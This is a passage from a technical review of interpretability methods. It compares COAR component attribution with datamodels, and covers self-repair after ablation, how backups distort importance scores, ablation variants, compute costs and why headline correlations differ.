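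Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether anything "switches on" after an ablation. They studied how four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting them, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

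Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly linearly. As the neurons' signal weakened, 52 of these 68 shifted towards supporting the verdict and 16 shifted away from it. In the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response. They conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

The evidence for a proportional response is good, at least on this task. But a straight line doesn't show that a component was opposing beforehand, since one that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the loss would also produce a straight line. Taken together, the eight backups in GPT-2 small were already helping before the ablation.

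Opposition between layers seems to be common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran seven model families on ordinary text and found that in five of them, each layer tends to partly reverse what the layer before it wrote. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the reversal changed almost in proportion. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, the two language model families on which Shah and colleagues tested COAR. COAR's accuracy on those two may not carry over to the other five.

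Not every ablation reveals compensation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use to tell living things from objects. A second search found no strong, compact backup, though it could have missed one spread over many components. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often dropped right after the change and recovered in later layers, but in one model, TabPFN 2.5, it typically did not recover from changes to early layers.

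### The effect on importance scores

A proportional response might sound harmless to a linear surrogate, but a surrogate is linear in the mask, and the mask switches components fully on or off. Let p be the mask entry of a component that contributes 1 to the output, and suppose that later components make up for a share r of its loss. If the later component is a backup with mask entry b, it adds r only when the first one is off:

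output = p + r × b × (1 − p) = p + rb − rpb

If it is an opposing component with mask entry e, it subtracts r only when the first one is on:

output = p − rpe

Both formulas contain an interaction term, −r times a product of two mask entries. With independent masks and an ablation fraction α, the regression weight of the first component is 1 − r(1 − α) in both. The weight is rα for the backup and −r(1 − α) for the opposing component. The table uses r = 0.7, the value for the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B.

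| Component | Leave-one-out | Regression, 5% ablated | Regression, 50% ablated | Regression, 75% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.30 | 0.335 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Its backup | 0 | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Opposing component | −0.70 | −0.665 | −0.35 | −0.175 |

Leave-one-out gives the first component less than a third of its direct contribution and misses the backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the name-writing heads were removed raised this to 94%.

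A regression on masks that each ablate about 5% of components is hardly better than leave-one-out, because the backup is still present in 95% of the masks. COAR's ablation fractions for image networks are about this low, so it should understate the effect of a component with a strong backup almost as much as leave-one-out does. COAR's better predictions must have another source, such as the many weak interactions that can together shift a score.

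Ablating a high fraction of components brings the first component's weight much closer to its direct contribution of 1, but only if most masks also remove all of its backups. Suppose any one of eight backups could restore the full 0.7. Even with 75% of components ablated, at least one backup would survive in 90% of the masks, and the first component's weight would be only 0.37.

Heavy ablation also removes parts of the network that a component depends on. The name-writing heads rely on earlier heads that mark which name occurs twice. If the first component and its backup both need one such head, every weight in their rows is multiplied by 1 − α. The first component's weight at 75% ablation is then 0.21, below its leave-one-out effect.

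Gupta and colleagues' pruning experiment gives some evidence about removing a large fraction of components. When they removed half of the heads at random, sparing those that suppress the predicted name, average repair was around zero. The total loss was therefore close to the sum of the removed heads' direct contributions. This may be because the backups were often removed too, but repair in some places could also have cancelled further damage in others.

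None of these studies measures how much of COAR's unexplained variance comes from compensation. The amount depends heavily on how complete the compensation is. In a network made up only of independent pairs like the first component and its backup, a linear fit at 10% ablation would leave 2% of the variance unexplained if the backups restored 32% of the loss, as in the largest Pythia model. It would leave 24% unexplained if they restored 70% of the loss, and 82% if they restored all of it. The estimate for ResNet-18, about 45%, falls within this range, but ResNet-18 classifies images, while self-repair was measured in language models and models for tabular data.

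Holding components at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues do, would directly test how much compensation contributes to the variance COAR leaves unexplained. One could repeat COAR's random ablations, hold the known backup and opposing components fixed whenever the mask keeps them, and measure how much that variance falls.

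## What carries over from training data to components

Datamodels and COAR both use random masks of a fixed size, record one image's correct-class margin under each mask, fit a weighted sum by least squares and test it on fresh masks. The regression does not account for how differently the two kinds of mask affect the network. When training images are left out, the network learns all of its weights without them. When filters are zeroed in a trained network, the other weights stay the same, so later layers remain tuned to the missing filters' original outputs.

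The table compares the main CIFAR-10 experiment for each method.

| | Datamodels | COAR |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a zero in the mask | no training on that image | that filter's weights set to zero |
| Length of the mask | 50,000 images | 2,306 filters |
| Share of zeros | 50% | 10% |
| Work for each mask | train a new network and run it | run the existing network |
| Number of masks | 300,000 | 50,000 |
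| Masks per coefficient | 6 | 22 |
| Same mask, same output? | no, because training is random | yes |
| What the surrogate describes | the average result of a training procedure | one trained network |
| Headline correlation | above 0.99, pooled over images | 0.74, averaged over images |

### One set of techniques for three questions

Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers should treat attribution to input features (such as pixels or words), to training data and to components as a single problem. They argue that methods for all three use the same techniques: perturbing something and measuring the change, computing gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. The methods differ mainly in what they attribute the output to. The Shapley value, for example, already has versions for input features, training examples and neurons.

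The paper arranges existing methods in a grid, with a row for each technique and a column for each kind of attribution, and treats the empty cells as ideas for research. For instance, methods based on second derivatives appear under features and training data but not under components.

The two fields overlap even more than the grid suggests, because one of its empty cells is easy to fill. The grid lists a version of the Banzhaf value for training data but none for components. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, is a player's average contribution when each of the other players takes part independently with probability one half. It equals the least-squares weight of a part when masks keep each part independently with the same probability. A datamodel fitted to random halves of the training set therefore approximates the Banzhaf values of the training images, apart from the lasso's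 shrinkage. COAR would do the same for filters if it ablated half of them, up to a common shift that masks of a fixed size cannot determine.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss opposing views, one of which is that the three fields have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. Each field has its own goals and natural comparisons. Researchers can compare data attribution with other ways of selecting training data, and component attribution with other ways of pruning a network. Zhang and colleagues accept this but maintain that a common view of all three is also useful.

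Another objection is that the methods can be classified in other ways. Researchers often divide feature attribution into methods that work on any model and methods made for particular kinds of model. This division doesn't help with components, because every component method depends on the model's internal structure. Some methods, such as non-linear surrogates and sparse autoencoders (which break a network's internal signals into simpler features), fit none of the three techniques. The paper replies that its categories cover most of the representative methods. It also mentions the view that each community means something different by "attribution", and considers that view compatible with its own.

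There is a strong case for using the same techniques on training data and components, and COAR is good evidence for it. But the grid only shows which methods exist, not how well they predict. A technique can predict well for training data and poorly for components, and the rest of the comparison gives several reasons to expect this.

### Many networks or one

Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the class of networks that a training procedure might produce, rather than any particular network. Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can have similar accuracy but disagree about individual images. Park and colleagues point out that the training data, by definition, cannot explain these disagreements. A datamodel can therefore be right about the average network but wrong about the one in use. COAR describes a particular network, but a second training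 run might produce one whose filters contribute to its predictions quite differently.

Training image 17 is the same image in every experiment, so researchers can compare datamodel weights between architectures entry by entry. Ilyas and colleagues give this as one advantage of using the weights as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image so that similar images have similar lists. When they clustered the images in each CIFAR-10 class by their datamodel weights, those in each cluster seemed to share distinctive visual features.

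They also looked for the directions in which these lists of weights vary most. The top 500 directions covered only half of the variation, while ten covered 90% of the variation in a network's own final-layer representation. They conclude that datamodel embeddings are richer, which may be true, but estimation errors in the weights would also spread the variation over many directions. Their retraining test is better evidence. When they removed the training images that mattered most for a direction and retrained, accuracy changed on the images at its two ends.

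Filter number 17 in one network has no counterpart in a second network, even one with the same architecture and training data, because the random starting weights influence which filter learns what. We therefore cannot compare COAR coefficients from two networks entry by entry. For future work, Shah and colleagues suggest using the coefficients to measure how similarly each network treats each pair of images, and then comparing those similarities between networks.

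### Leaving out and switching off

Training without an image is still an ordinary training run. The only side effect is that a smaller training set usually means fewer weight updates, and masks of a fixed size keep the number of updates constant.

Switching off a filter is less clean than removing a training example, because it pushes later activations out of their usual range. Shah and colleagues say COAR aims to predict the effect of this shift, so each coefficient reflects both the effect of removing the filter's contribution and the disturbance caused by an unusual value.

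The most common alternative to zeroing is mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. Suppose the margin contains the product of two filters' outputs. Each output is 3 for this photograph and averages 2 over all photographs, so the product before ablation is 9.

- If we zero one filter, the product falls by 9. Zeroing both also lowers it by 9, but additivity predicts 18.
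- If we set one filter to its average, the product falls by 3. Setting both to their averages lowers it by 5, and additivity predicts 6.

The additive prediction is off by the product of the two changes, which is 3 × 3 = 9 in the first case and 1 × 1 = 1 in the second. Smaller changes to the outputs therefore make the network look more additive, which is also why halving activations worked so well for COAR.

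Zeroing a filter measures the effect of its entire output, while mean ablation measures only the effect of the difference between its output on this photograph and its average output. A filter that gives the same output for every photograph has no effect under mean ablation, but zeroing it can do a lot of damage if later layers depend on that constant. Mean ablation seems more suitable for explaining why a network labeled this photograph "cat", while zeroing is the relevant test for someone who plans to delete filters.

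The average can also be a value that the filter rarely or never outputs. If a filter outputs 10 for the one photograph in ten that shows stripes and 0 for all others, its average is 1. Copying the filter's output from a randomly chosen photograph avoids this, much as McGrath and colleagues did with whole layers of a language model. But the copied value may indicate stripes where there are none, and the result depends on which photograph is drawn. This brings back the kind of noise that COAR otherwise avoids, so each mask needs several runs.

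*Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's average loss. A constant carries no information about the input, so the damage that remains under the best constant comes from the missing information. Any further damage under zeroing or mean ablation comes from a poor choice of constant. However, these constants have to be searched for, and COAR would need thousands of them. The best constant for one filter may also depend on which others are ablated.

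COAR works with any of these methods, but Shah and colleagues test only one alternative, halving. So it is unclear how much of COAR's unexplained variance comes from activations outside their usual range and how much comes from interactions that would remain under a gentler ablation.

### Half of the images but a tenth of the filters

Datamodels mostly keep 50% of the training examples, while COAR keeps 90% to 95% of the components, because removing components harms a network much more than removing training examples. Training on half of CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by only three points, whereas zeroing 15% of a ResNet's filters seriously damages the network.

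Removing so few filters makes each mask less informative. If masks keep each part with probability q and the unexplained variance stays the same, the information one mask provides about a coefficient is proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when half the parts are kept and 0.0475 when 95% are. The 100,000 ablations for ResNet-50 therefore determine its coefficients about as precisely as 19,000 ablations of half the filters would, if the network still worked with that many removed.

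Low ablation fractions also hide redundancy, so a datamodel is much better at detecting a pair of duplicate images than COAR is at detecting a filter and its backup. In TRAK, Park and colleagues average over networks trained on different random subsets, partly to handle duplicated examples and other redundancy in the data.

COAR has to extrapolate less than a datamodel does. To predict the effect of removing a few images from the full training set, a datamodel extrapolates from networks trained on half of it. COAR's masks keep 90% or 95% of the filters, so they are already close to the complete network.

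### What each method costs

COAR's masks also take far less compute. We can measure the compute in forward passes, each of which runs one image through a network once. Vary and colleagues train each of their CIFAR-10 networks on 25,000 images for 24 rounds, which takes 600,000 forward passes. Each forward pass also requires a backward pass to compute the gradients, which usually takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so one training run is equivalent to roughly 1.8 million forward passes.

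| Task on CIFAR-10 | Forward passes, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| COAR for one image | 50,000 |
| Training one network on half of the data | 1.8 million |
| COAR for all 10,000 test images | 500 million |
| Running 300,000 trained networks on all test images | 3 billion |
| Training those 300,000 networks | 540 billion |

If the datamodel networks trained for about as long, COAR needs roughly a thousandth of the computation that datamodels need for the whole test set. This estimate ignores network size, and COAR's ResNet-18 is larger than the ResNet-9 used for datamodels. Even running the trained datamodel networks on the test images takes six times as many forward passes as COAR uses in total.

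For a single image, the ratio is about ten million to one, because datamodels require training the whole pool of networks even for one target. The compute COAR needs grows with the number of images, which suits editing because editing needs only a few. Making ResNet-50 forget "chain-link fence" required coefficients for 60 images, or six million forward passes at 100,000 ablations per image.

### Why 0.99 and 0.74 are not comparable

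Datamodels' correlation of more than 0.99 and COAR's 0.74 can't be compared directly because they are calculated differently. The datamodels figure is calculated across pooled images with training noise averaged out, while the COAR figure comes from a separate correlation for each image.

A small example shows how much pooling matters. Suppose we test a surrogate on two images with three masks each.

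| | True margins | Predicted margins | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard image | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 |
| Easy image | 9, 10, 11 | 10, 9, 11 | 0.5 |
| Both together | all six | all six | 0.98 |

The surrogate is mediocre for both images, but the pooled correlation is nearly perfect because the surrogate correctly predicts which image is easier. If its predictions for the easy image were 10, 11 and 9, the correlation for that image would be −0.5, but the pooled correlation would still be 0.96.

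Pooling across images would raise COAR's correlation just as much. If margins varied three times as much between images as between masks, a correlation of 0.74 within each image would become 0.98 after pooling.

The amount of training noise confirms that datamodels' correlation of 0.99 depends on pooling across images. Vary and colleagues estimate a noise ratio of 3.43 for CIFAR-10. At that ratio, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.98 with averages of 100 networks for a typical image.

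A fairer comparison requires a datamodel score computed separately for each image. The linear datamodeling score is computed this way, and so is the datamodels' rank correlation of 0.320 with single networks, which came to roughly 0.67 after allowing for training noise. COAR's figure, however, is a Pearson correlation. For outputs that follow a bell curve, Vary and colleagues convert between the two with the formula rank correlation = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson correlation / 2). This converts 0.320 to a Pearson correlation of 0.333 and raises the noise-free estimate to 0.70.

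So the datamodel's score is about 0.70, compared with 0.74 for COAR. The 0.70 is a rough estimate because it uses one typical noise ratio for all images, but it suggests that the two methods predict about equally well, despite the large gap between their headline figures.

The reasons for their errors are different. The datamodel has 50,000 weights to estimate from 100,000 very noisy outputs. Even if the effects of training images added up exactly, plain least squares would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with the noise-free margins. The lasso does better because it sets most weights to zero. The datamodel could therefore score 0.70 even if the effects were perfectly additive, and a larger pool of networks should raise that score. COAR's 0.74 is already close to 0.75, the estimated limit for any linear function of ResNet-18's mask.

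MAGIC allows a comparison without noise because it fixes all the randomness in training. Like COAR, it describes a single network. Each of its coefficients measures the effect of one training example with the rest of the training set present, so the closest equivalent for components is leave-one-out. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual results when 1% of CIFAR-10 was missing, while leave-one-out reached only 0.34 when 5% of ResNet-50's filters were missing.

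These tests differ in the share removed, the network and the recorded output, so the gap is only approximate. But in one of COAR's language-model tests, Shah and colleagues also removed just 1% of the components. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-2 and 0.66 for Phi-2, compared with 0.97 for MAGIC on Gemma-2B. Part of Phi-2's shortfall is due to too few ablations. Even so, the effects of small random removals seem closer to additive for training examples than for components. This makes sense because one training image among 50,000 rarely depends on another, whereas most filters receive their input from other filters.
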